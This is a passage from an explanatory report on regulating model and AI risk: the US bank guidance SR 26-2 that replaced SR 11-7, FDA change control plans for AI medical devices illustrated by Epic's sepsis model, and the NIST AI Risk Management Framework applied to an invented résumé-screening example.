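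The index also gives the same value whichever way the scores move, so a bank has to look at the bands to see whether its applicants have become riskier or safer. It does not measure accuracy either. If the bank advertises to younger people, the index may rise even though the model still predicts their defaults well. The index stays at zero if a recession doubles defaults in every band but the same sort of people apply, and the bank could then discover only through outcomes analysis that the model had become too optimistic.

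### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies issued new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), states that the new guidance replaces SR 11-7. The OCC's notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinds the 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps most of the earlier ideas. Effective challenge still requires expertise, independence and standing within the organisation. Conceptual soundness, monitoring and outcomes analysis remain, and the principles still apply to purchased models. The main changes are to how much a bank should do and the consequences of doing less.

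| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Review | At least once a year for each model | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Validators | Generally staff who did not build and do not use the model | Rigour of the review matters more than organisational structure |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Common industry practice |
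| Status | Banks should make their policies consistent with it | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

Under SR 26-2, a bank adjusts its effort to a model's "materiality", which depends on how much business the model affects and how important its purpose is. For an immaterial model, it may be enough to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. If the business need is urgent, the bank may use a model before validating it, provided that it considers suitable controls, such as limits on use. Adjusting effort to materiality sensibly frees validators from yearly reviews of trivial models, but it also gives more weight to the bank's own judgement of what is trivial. Because the new definition of model risk counts only financial consequences, a model that wrongly rejects a small group of creditworthy applicants could rank low, since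 the bank loses little on each applicant even though the applicants may lose a good deal. Fair-lending law still applies to such a model.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. They recognize that it may also be relevant to smaller banks that have many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking, since size is only a rough guide to model risk.

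The guidance is also explicitly non-binding. The Federal Reserve text states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank merely for having no model inventory, but can act if the bank manages its models so badly that its soundness is in doubt. American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be legally a rule even though it was labelled guidance, and argues that SR 26-2 has the same structure. However, SR 11-7 contained no comparable promise to withhold criticism.

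### What the new guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 limits the term "model" to complex quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet total, and "deterministic rule-based processes and software" with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. A billing program that adds a late fee after 14 days is therefore not a model. A printed table that converts an applicant's answers into a credit score always gives the same score for the same answers, but it is still a model because someone used statistics to choose the points.

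The second exclusion, in a footnote, covers generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal. The footnote describes both as "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". The principles apply to "traditional statistical and quantitative models and non-generative, non-agentic AI models". For everything else, the Federal Reserve text leaves each bank to work out suitable controls through its own risk management.

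The guidance covers systems that fall between the simplest software and generative or agentic AI. Excluding the simplest software does little harm because engineers can check it against written rules. The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI because they consider it too unsettled. They define neither term, so a bank that uses a large language model only to sort complaints into five categories has to decide for itself whether the guidance applies.

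### Whether the newest systems belong outside

Stanley (2026) reports in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators consider definitive guidance impractical while the technology is changing so fast, but maintains that banks still have to address its risks. The three parts of validation are hard to apply to a chatbot. A bank usually cannot inspect the design of a supplier's language model, there may be no single correct reply to compare with the chatbot's answer, and the supplier may change the model between reviews. American Banker acknowledges that rigidly applying SR 11-7 to language models was creating uncertainty and slowing their careful introduction. The American Bankers Association, a trade group, welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation.

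Some of these difficulties also arise outside generative AI. SR 26-2 acknowledges that suppliers of ordinary models may withhold their code, data and methods, but it still covers those models. Not all of the industry had asked to drop the old framework. The Consumer Bankers Association argued in a comment to the White House's science office that clarifying the 2011 guidance would reduce barriers to adopting AI, but called the guidance an effective foundation even for banks bringing AI into their products (CBA, 2025).

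The main criticism, made in American Banker's article, is that the agencies removed a framework that did not fit without replacing it. For many chatbots, the loss is smaller than this criticism suggests. SR 11-7 covered only methods with quantitative outputs, so a chatbot's written reply was already a doubtful case, and banks had only a general instruction to control more qualitative methods rigorously. But if a bank uses a language model to estimate an applicant's probability of default from their file, the estimate fits the 2011 definition, and the bank can eventually compare it with whether the borrower defaulted. SR 26-2 still excludes the system because it is generative. This exclusion is hard to justify, since outcomes analysis would work much as it does for any other credit model.

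AI agents can also pass errors to one another, because one agent's output can become the next one's input, and an error can spread before anyone notices. American Banker contrasts this with SR 11-7, under which each model had an owner, a validator and performance thresholds. It cites a Deloitte survey in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21 per cent had a mature way of governing them. The survey covers companies in general, so it is only indirect evidence of how well banks are prepared.

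### What examiners do in the meantime

Supervisors still oversee banks' use of the excluded systems. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners now ask about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches during routine examinations. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some usable tools. State regulators, who supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, have gone further. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to bring agentic AI under closer control.

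On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It suggests that banks may classify a system by the consequences of failure and the authority they give it, and notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text. The OCC plans to update the document regularly, which weakens the argument that the technology moves too fast for guidance. The framework creates no expectations for banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves by it. A bank would still be unwise to ignore it, because it indicates what examiners may consider, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for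 Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out.

The three agencies also said in April that they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued it.

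## Medical devices whose models change after approval

Hospitals usually learn within days whether a patient has developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Even so, hundreds of US hospitals had adopted a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, before a 2021 study found it much less accurate than Epic had reported. Epic then released a revised model. A medical device's model may likewise perform worse in use than in its maker's tests, and the maker may change it after approval, so regulators face both problems.

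### The 2021 test of Epic's sepsis model

A University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong tested the model on past records from the university's hospital. The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). About 7 per cent of the stays involved sepsis.

The team measured the model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the team found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

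Each hospital chooses the threshold score at which the model raises an alert. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that, at a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18 per cent of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. In 1,000 stays with 70 cases of sepsis, staff would receive alerts about 180 patients, of whom about 22 would have sepsis. The model would miss the other 48 cases.

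Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A prediction could therefore count as correct even if a doctor had already recognised the sepsis. The Michigan team left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals do before launch. This could explain the number of alerts, but not the AUC, which summarises performance at every threshold. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, about 7 per cent of those with sepsis.

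### What the revised model improved

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had each retrained it. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

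| Health system | Threshold score | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7 to 14 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But thresholds differ so much between hospitals that one can't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUC but more false alarms per true case than Oregon, because sepsis was rarer among its patients.

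The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count by then, because Epic considers early scores unreliable without one. These patients made up 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to staff. Over 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition Epic used for training, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a clinician ordered a lactate test, a common early step when staff suspect sepsis.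 A hospital comparing two models therefore has to check that their makers defined sepsis the same way and measured accuracy at the same stage of care.

### Hazards, hazardous situations and harm

Makers of medical devices manage such risks under ISO 14971, an international standard that separates three things people often run together:

- A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a low score for a patient who is becoming septic.
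- A hazardous situation is one in which somebody is exposed to the hazard. A nurse sees the low score and puts off calling a doctor.
- Harm is injury or damage to health, such as organ failure after late treatment. The standard also counts damage to property and the environment.

The maker estimates how likely the hazardous situation is and how likely it is to end in harm. Suppose the model misses 48 cases in 1,000 stays, as in the 2021 study, and staff notice nine in ten of those patients in time. Late treatment then affects about five patients. If staff come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance and notice only seven in ten, late treatment affects about 14. Testing the model alone would not reveal this increase, because the model's accuracy has not changed.

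ISO 14971 ranks the ways to reduce a risk that is too high. The maker should first try to make the design safer, for instance by withholding a score when the blood count is missing. The second choice is a protective measure, such as having a nurse examine each flagged patient. Warnings and training come last because they depend on people remembering them.

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, publishes TIR34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The guide keeps the standard's process and helps makers identify hazards that a conventional device may not have, such as biased training data, users who trust the output too much, and models that keep learning during use.

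### Assuming that software will fail

Another standard, IEC 62304, covers the development of medical software. It assigns software to class A, B or C according to the harm it could contribute to, with the strictest requirements for class C, where death or serious injury is possible. The current text dates from 2006, and *Amendment 1* made the classification risk-based in 2015, so makers can take account of safeguards outside the software. But when they choose the class, they must still assume a 100 per cent probability that the software will fail.

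The reason is that there is no agreed way to estimate how often a programming error will cause a failure. An error may do nothing for years until a particular input triggers it, and then cause the same failure every time that input recurs. Assuming the worst stops a maker from skipping careful development by claiming that an error is unlikely to cause a failure.

With a learned model, however, testers can measure the error rate. At the thresholds in the table, the revised sepsis model missed 40 per cent of cases. If the maker assumed 100 per cent instead, a good model would look no safer than a useless one, and retraining could never reduce the estimated risk. It makes more sense to use the 100 per cent assumption to decide how rigorously to develop the software, and to use measured error rates to estimate how often patients will be harmed.

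A second edition of IEC 62304 was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026). It would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour and put guidance on AI in an annex that adds no requirements. Slides from Qualio, a software vendor, indicate that the lower level would be open to software that is "very unlikely" to contribute to harm. Qualio also asks whether the 100 per cent rule will survive. If it does not, makers will find it easier to argue that a model's low error rate justifies less rigorous development, and the quality of their test data will matter more.

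### The predetermined change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, apart from some functions that Congress has excluded. A maker generally needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is a heavy burden for a maker that expects to retrain its model every year, so in December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

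FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and a new version under the same title (2025) the following August. Both describe a plan in three parts, which the 2024 text sets out in detail:

1. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. The maker states whether people or the software itself will carry them out, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version. FDA will consider plans for models that update themselves, but suggests that makers set firm boundaries for such updates.
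2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The maker sets the pass mark beforehand and keeps the test data away from the developers. It compares each new version with the original as well as the latest one. Otherwise five updates could each lose 2 percentage points of accuracy, and nobody would notice that the device had lost 10.
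3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including harm and bias, and then of all the changes together.

FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Once FDA has authorised both, the maker can carry out the listed changes without asking again. The maker must follow the authorised plan, although the guidance itself is not binding. A maker that departs from the plan will generally be selling a device that is legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can seek to seize the product or obtain an injunction.

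### Retraining an X-ray classifier

One of FDA's examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The maker wants to retrain it to detect more misplaced tubes and to work with more X-ray machines.

FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the software now finds 85 per cent of misplaced tubes. The plan requires the retrained version to find at least 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval wholly above 85, and to raise no more false alarms than before. In a test on 500 new X-rays of misplaced tubes, it finds 460, or 92 per cent. The interval runs from about 89 to 94 per cent, so the update passes on this measure. If it had found 46 out of only 50, the rate would also be 92 per cent, but the interval would run from about 81 to 97 and the update would fail.

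| Change | What the maker may do |
|---|---|
| Retraining that meets every target | Release it under the plan |
| Retraining that misses a target | Record the failure and keep the old version |
| A new X-ray machine on which results are equivalent, as the plan requires | Release it under the plan |
| Retraining checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan | Probably seek a new authorisation |
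| Detecting a pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung | Seek a new authorisation |

In FDA's example, the software detects a pneumothorax as accurately as it detects a misplaced tube, but the maker still has to apply again because the plan did not include this use. That seems right, because if radiologists rely on the queue to find a pneumothorax, they create risks that nobody has assessed, and a mistake may have different consequences even if the accuracy is the same. FDA applies the same rule to a patient monitor that, after retraining, can predict a crisis. The maker can't advertise this ability without a new submission.

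A recent update to Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans, shows a plan in use. The first version used only the scan, and the second also uses age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for the maker. The second version identified 44.6 per cent of patients with the disease, up from 41.0 per cent, and correctly cleared 88.0 per cent of the others, up from 86.6 per cent. Neither gain was statistically significant.

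The plan required the new version to meet the same targets as the original on both measures, and to score no more than 10 percentage points below the original on either. The update stayed well within the 10-point limit, but that limit is loose on its own. For software that finds 41 per cent of cases, a 10-point drop would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to find.

### Use of the plans, and monitoring after release

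The FDA had authorised 1,451 AI devices by the end of 2025, including 295 that year, according to a vendor's press release, PR Urgent's *New FDA Data Requirements for AI-Enabled SaMD* (2026). Most makers have not yet adopted change plans, and those that have may not have used them. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent, and more than half of these were in radiology.

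FDA expects makers that have a plan for model changes to keep monitoring safety and performance as they release updates. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the agency's January 2025 draft guidance on the full life cycle of AI devices also discusses monitoring for drift. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the agency planned to issue a final version, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI guidance among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. In August 2026, FDA also asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

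Little has been published on how well anyone monitors these devices, and the history of Epic's model is not encouraging. The large outside tests described above came about three years after each version's release. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, while 95 had the second. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Dutta and colleagues looked for drift week by week and found none, but their study lasted less than six months.

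Buyers also have little to compare their own results with. Only 26 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had public summaries that reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the data. A hospital that sees worse results in one group may be unable to tell whether the model has drifted or never worked well for that group.

A model's alerts can also distort the results of monitoring. Wong and colleagues counted patients as septic only if staff had taken cultures and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt staff to do both, and the prediction then counts as correct. Sepsis rates at the four systems did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. The researchers say the problem has no standard solution. Hiding the scores, as Mass General Brigham did, avoids it only until the hospital starts using them.

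### Changes that nobody foresaw

The main criticism of change plans is that they cover only what the maker could predict when it applied. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a November 2026 article on a European Union proposal to introduce similar plans, argues that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot predict the changes they will need. Many makers in Europe now leave their models unchanged after launch, because each significant change can require a new assessment.

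According to FDA's 2024 guidance, the limit exists because the agency believes it would struggle to judge in advance whether a device would remain safe after most changes to the conditions or patients it is meant for. FDA therefore wants specific changes that the maker can test. A maker can ask to amend its plan, but FDA expects this will generally require a new submission.

This answer is convincing for new uses such as detecting a pneumothorax, but less so for repairs. If hospitals buy a new type of scanner that makes a classifier less accurate, and the plan doesn't cover it, the maker may have a better model ready and still have to wait for authorisation to release it. Until then, hospitals can only keep using the less accurate version or switch it off.

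## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The bank guidance and the FDA's change plans each apply to one industry. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organisations of any size in any sector, whether they develop, buy or use AI systems. The first part explains how to think about AI risk and describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The second part covers four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a short description of something an organisation should have in place, with a label such as MEASURE 2.11.

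### Seven characteristics of a trustworthy system

An organisation can use the characteristics as a list of ways a system could go wrong. Each characteristic has a matching subcategory in the Measure function. The questions in this table are examples for a model that screens résumés.

| Characteristic | Example question | Subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Do the people it scores highly turn out to be able to do the job? | MEASURE 2.5 |
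| Safe | Could its mistakes endanger anyone's life, health or property? | MEASURE 2.6 |
| Secure and resilient | Can an applicant raise a score by hiding text in the file? | MEASURE 2.7 |
| Accountable and transparent | Do applicants know that a model screened them, and whom to ask about it? | MEASURE 2.8 |
| Explainable and interpretable | Can a recruiter find out why an applicant got a low score? | MEASURE 2.9 |
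| Privacy-enhanced | Could it infer an illness from a gap in someone's employment? | MEASURE 2.10 |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Does it miss more qualified applicants from one group? | MEASURE 2.11 |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a model that cannot pick out good applicants is not worth using even if it is secure and protects privacy. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics. Transparency does not guarantee that a system is accurate or fair, but without it outsiders have trouble finding out.

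The characteristics can conflict. An employer that never records applicants' ages protects their privacy but cannot check whether the model misses a larger share of older applicants. NIST expects such trade-offs and says analysis can reveal how large they are but not settle which side to favour. That choice depends on the values at stake, and NIST wants organisations to make it openly and be able to justify it. It also warns that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so an employer should not average its scores on the seven characteristics, which would let good security offset unfairness.

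NIST describes three kinds of bias, all of which can occur without prejudice. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society, for example a company's long habit of recruiting at universities. Computational and statistical bias often comes from an unrepresentative sample. Human-cognitive bias affects how people use information, as when a recruiter reads a résumé less carefully after seeing a low score from a model. Retraining the model on better data would not change the recruiter's behaviour.

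### What each function involves

Directors and senior managers do much of the work in Govern, which has six categories and 19 subcategories. They find out which laws apply, decide how much risk management the organisation needs, and make sure someone keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans how to retire them. They assign roles, arrange training and take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. They also collect views from outside the project team and prepare for the failure of any high-risk system from a supplier. Project teams therefore start with policies to follow and know who can make which decisions.

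The Map function has five categories and 18 subcategories. It calls for people who know the setting as well as the technology, such as designers, lawyers, specialists in the field and members of communities the system may affect. They record the system's purpose, its users, the limits of its knowledge and how people will oversee it. They also examine its benefits and the harm its errors could do, financial or otherwise, and look for risks in components from suppliers. By the end, they should know enough for an initial decision on whether the job needs AI at all and whether to go ahead. If they go ahead, they give the testers a list of possible impacts, with estimates of how likely and how large each one is.

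The Measure function has four categories and 22 subcategories. Testers choose methods for measuring the identified risks, starting with the most significant, and test the system in conditions similar to those of its intended use. They report how uncertain their results are, keep monitoring after launch, and include complaints and appeals in the evaluation. They also check whether their metrics are effective. Managers then receive the test results and a record of the unmeasured risks.

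The Manage function has four categories and 13 subcategories. Managers decide whether the system achieves its purpose and should proceed, which risks to address first, and how to respond to them. They assign resources, monitor changes in suppliers' models, and prepare to recover from unforeseen risks or switch the system off. Operators report what they learn after launch to the people doing Map and Measure.

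This sequence resembles the ISO process: Map covers context and identification, Measure covers analysis, and Manage covers evaluation and treatment. But NIST says the actions are not a checklist, and not necessarily an ordered set of steps. Once an organisation has a governance structure, it can start with any of these functions and choose the subcategories it has the means to carry out, though NIST expects most users to begin with Map.

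### Authority and independence

NIST calls Govern a cross-cutting function, meaning it continues throughout the other three, Map, Measure and Manage. Those three deal with particular systems, but the people who carry them out depend on decisions they can't make themselves.

Several parts of the framework depend on the organisation's risk tolerance. The organisation uses it to decide how much risk management to do (GOVERN 1.3) and documents it (MAP 1.5). The team considers the consequences of errors in relation to it (MAP 3.2). Testers use it to decide how widely to consult (MEASURE 1.3) and whether the remaining safety risk is too high (MEASURE 2.6). If each team set its own tolerance, one could launch a system that another team in the same company would have rejected. A team also needs authority from senior management to switch off a system that the sales department relies on.

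NIST admits that using the framework will not by itself produce the right culture or incentives. It says these depend on commitment from senior people and may require change across an industry.

NIST also recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it, because of bias within the team and conflicts of interest. Under MEASURE 1.3, regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both. For example, developers who have spent months on a résumé model may test it on the kinds of résumé they had in mind when they built it, and they may have promised to meet a deadline.

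This is close to the "effective challenge" that bank regulators expect, but with less emphasis on the verifiers' influence. No subcategory gives them a veto. Under GOVERN 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about risk, and an organisation can follow MEASURE 1.3 using only its own employees. Verifiers who report to the head of product may be independent of the developers and still find it hard to delay a launch.

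### One risk traced through the subcategories

In this invented example, a retail chain buys a model that scores résumés and passes the highest-scoring ones to the chain's recruiters. The chain receives 50,000 applications a year, including 10,000 from people over 40. About 30 per cent of applicants in each age group are qualified, which makes 12,000 qualified younger people and 3,000 qualified older ones.

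**MAP 5.1, likelihood and magnitude.** Before any testing, the project team considers how the chain will use the model, what happened with similar systems, public reports of incidents and comments from outsiders. It thinks the model will probably miss a larger share of qualified older applicants than of younger ones, because the supplier trained it on past hires, most of whom were under 40. The team cannot yet estimate the gap, but it can calculate that each extra percentage point in the miss rate for older applicants would deny another 30 qualified people a year the chance of an interview.

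For **MEASURE 2.11 (fairness and bias)**, recruiters who have not seen the model's scores read past applications until they have found 400 qualified people in each age group. The model had rejected 40 of the younger people (10 per cent) and 100 of the older ones (25 per cent). The gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 20. Over a year, the model rejects about 450 more qualified older people than it would if the two rates were equal.

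With only 40 people in each group, the same percentages would have given an interval from about −1 to 31 points, so the testers could not have ruled out chance. They would also have missed the problem if they had calculated only the overall miss rate of 13 per cent. The result still depends on the recruiters' judgement of who is qualified. If the recruiters undervalue older applicants too, they may have counted only the most impressive ones as qualified, and the true gap could be larger.

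Under **MANAGE 1.2**, managers rank risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. The model also fails to open about 2,000 files a year, a more common problem than the age gap. But the software flags those files and recruiters read them by hand, so the managers put the age gap first.

**MANAGE 1.3, response.** The managers compare the four responses that NIST lists:

| Response | Extra qualified older people missed each year | What the chain has to do |
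|---|---|---|
| Accept | About 450 | Record the decision |
| Transfer | About 450 | Get the supplier to agree to pay legal claims |
| Mitigate | About 120 | Have the supplier retrain the model, then test it again |
| Avoid | Unknown | Have recruiters read everything, at about 2,500 hours a year |

The last row is unknown because the chain has never tested its recruiters, whose miss rates may also differ by applicants' age. MANAGE 2.1 calls for considering alternatives that do not use AI, and NIST acknowledges that a human baseline for such comparisons is hard to establish. The chain chooses retraining, which cuts the miss rate for older applicants to 14 per cent and leaves the rate for younger ones at 10. It records the remaining 4-point gap under MANAGE 1.4, which covers residual risk.

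**MANAGE 2.4** covers switching a system off. The chain gives its head of recruitment the responsibility and authority to do this. Testers will repeat the age test every three months with new applications, and she will act if the gap exceeds 8 points. The limit has to be well above 4 because each test is only a sample. If the true gap stays at 4 points, about one test in 25 will exceed 8 by chance. But a true gap of 8 points would trigger the limit only about half the time.

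A year later, the chain starts using the model for warehouse jobs, the measured gap rises to 11 points, and the head of recruitment switches the model off. Her recruiters now have to spend about 200 hours a month reading résumés. The project team returns to Map because it hadn't considered warehouse jobs when it first listed the risks.

### Why NIST designed it this way

Congress asked for a voluntary resource in the law that led to the framework. NIST also wanted organisations to be able to use it under any country's laws and alongside the risk management they already do. A company that operates in several countries can therefore keep one set of procedures and add whatever each country's laws require.

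NIST describes outcomes and leaves the methods to the organisation. For example, GOVERN 2.1 calls for documented roles that are clear to everyone involved, but a five-person firm might do this on one page and a bank might need a department. NIST put suggested actions in a separate online Playbook, which is also voluntary and was meant to be updated often. Rules about particular tests would have gone out of date quickly, and many would not have suited both a résumé model and a system that compresses video.

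The outcomes differ in how much they require. Under MEASURE 2.5 and 2.6, an organisation has to demonstrate that the system is valid, reliable and safe, and that the remaining safety risk is within its tolerance. Under MEASURE 2.11, it only has to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The retail chain met that requirement when it recorded the 15-point gap. The wording on privacy and security is similarly weak. Any pressure to fix what the testers find has to come from Manage, the organisation's own policies or the law.

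NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, within any legal or professional limits, because acceptable risk depends on the use, differs between organisations and changes over time. This is reasonable for a document with such a wide scope, since a 10 per cent miss rate might be tolerable in a tool that recommends training courses but unacceptable in one that detects sepsis.

Profiles are NIST's way of fitting the general framework to a particular case. A use-case profile applies the subcategories to one setting, and NIST gives hiring as an example. A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity that many industries share, as NIST's later profile for generative AI does. An organisation can also write a current profile, which describes what it does now, and a target profile, which describes what it wants to be doing. For the retail chain, two lines of such a comparison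 might look like this:

| Subcategory | Current profile | Target profile | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.11 | Tests overall accuracy once a year | Tests miss rates by age every three months | Pay recruiters to read 800 or more extra résumés per test |
| MANAGE 2.4 | Nobody has authority to switch the model off | The head of recruitment has it | Change her job description and keep staff available |

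The chain can estimate the cost of each action and start with the one that matters most. A small company can set a modest target instead of claiming that it will carry out all 72 subcategories. NIST prescribes no template for profiles, so two companies' profiles may be hard to compare. An organisation that sets an easy target will also find few gaps.

MEASURE 1.1 unusually requires the organisation to document the risks and characteristics that it will not or cannot measure. The retail chain does not ask applicants about disabilities, so it cannot calculate a miss rate for disabled people. If its report covered only age and sex, a manager could easily assume that the testers had found no other problem. NIST points out that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. It also helps to record whether the chain cannot measure a risk or will not, because it could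 measure the second kind if it spent the money. For risks that are hard to assess with existing techniques, MEASURE 3.2 calls for considering other ways to track them.

### Following the framework while accepting a high risk

An organisation can follow the subcategories diligently and still run a harmful system. Suppose the retail chain had set its tolerance at a 20-point gap. It could have tested the model, documented the 15-point gap, ranked the risk and accepted it, which MANAGE 1.3 allows. Its documentation might even have been better than that of a competitor whose model treats older people fairly.

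Defenders of the framework reply that the chain would still have to obey discrimination law, which GOVERN 1.1 requires it to understand and manage, and that a named executive would be responsible for the decision. They add that the chain would have created a dated record that it knew about the gap, which a court or a journalist might later obtain, and that some managers will choose differently if they have to sign such a record.

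Those replies are weaker where no law sets a limit and nobody outside the organisation sees the documents. MANAGE 1.4 covers residual risk to a system's buyers and end users. NIST defines end users as the people who use the system, which in hiring means the recruiters. A rejected applicant is instead an "affected individual". Other subcategories provide for affected people to appeal and to hear about incidents and errors, but an applicant who knows only about their own rejection cannot detect a gap between two age groups.

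The NIST framework leaves organizations to set their own risk tolerance, and a single limit could hardly have worked for every use of AI. A customer therefore learns little about how risky a product is from hearing that its supplier follows the framework. The customer would learn more by asking the supplier what tolerance it set, what it found in testing and which risks it did not measure.

### Evidence of adoption and effect

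The framework's short section on its own effectiveness contains no results. NIST says that its future work will include evaluations, including ways to measure improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems. It encourages organisations to check periodically whether the framework has helped them, and lists nine benefits it expects, including clearer decisions about whether to launch a system, better information sharing and more capacity for testing. All nine concern what organisations know, how they work or how well they can test. The list does not include fewer wrongful rejections or injuries, although preventing such harms is presumably the framework's purpose.

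A percentage for adoption of the framework means little unless the reader knows who ran the survey, which companies answered and what counted as adoption. The definition of adoption matters particularly because NIST lets organisations choose among the subcategories. A company that has written an AI policy and one that tests every model by age and sex could both truthfully say they have adopted the framework. There appears to be no rigorous study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how widely organisations apply it, or whether those that apply it cause less harm.

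Such a study would be difficult. Companies that volunteer to use the framework may have been more careful from the start, so a simple comparison with other companies would overstate its benefits. Companies that test more will also find more problems, and could look worse than companies that never checked. A large employer could avoid some of this bias by introducing the framework in a few divisions at a time and having the same outside team measure miss rates in every division before and after.

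The lack of evidence does not show that the framework fails. We have good reason to expect some of its practices to help, such as testing each group separately and having someone other than the developer check the result. In the retail example, those steps exposed a problem that the overall miss rate did not reveal. But they help applicants only if the company acts on the result, and nobody seems to have studied whether companies do. The framework's costs are more certain than its benefits, and NIST acknowledges that small and medium-sized organisations may face different challenges from large ones.

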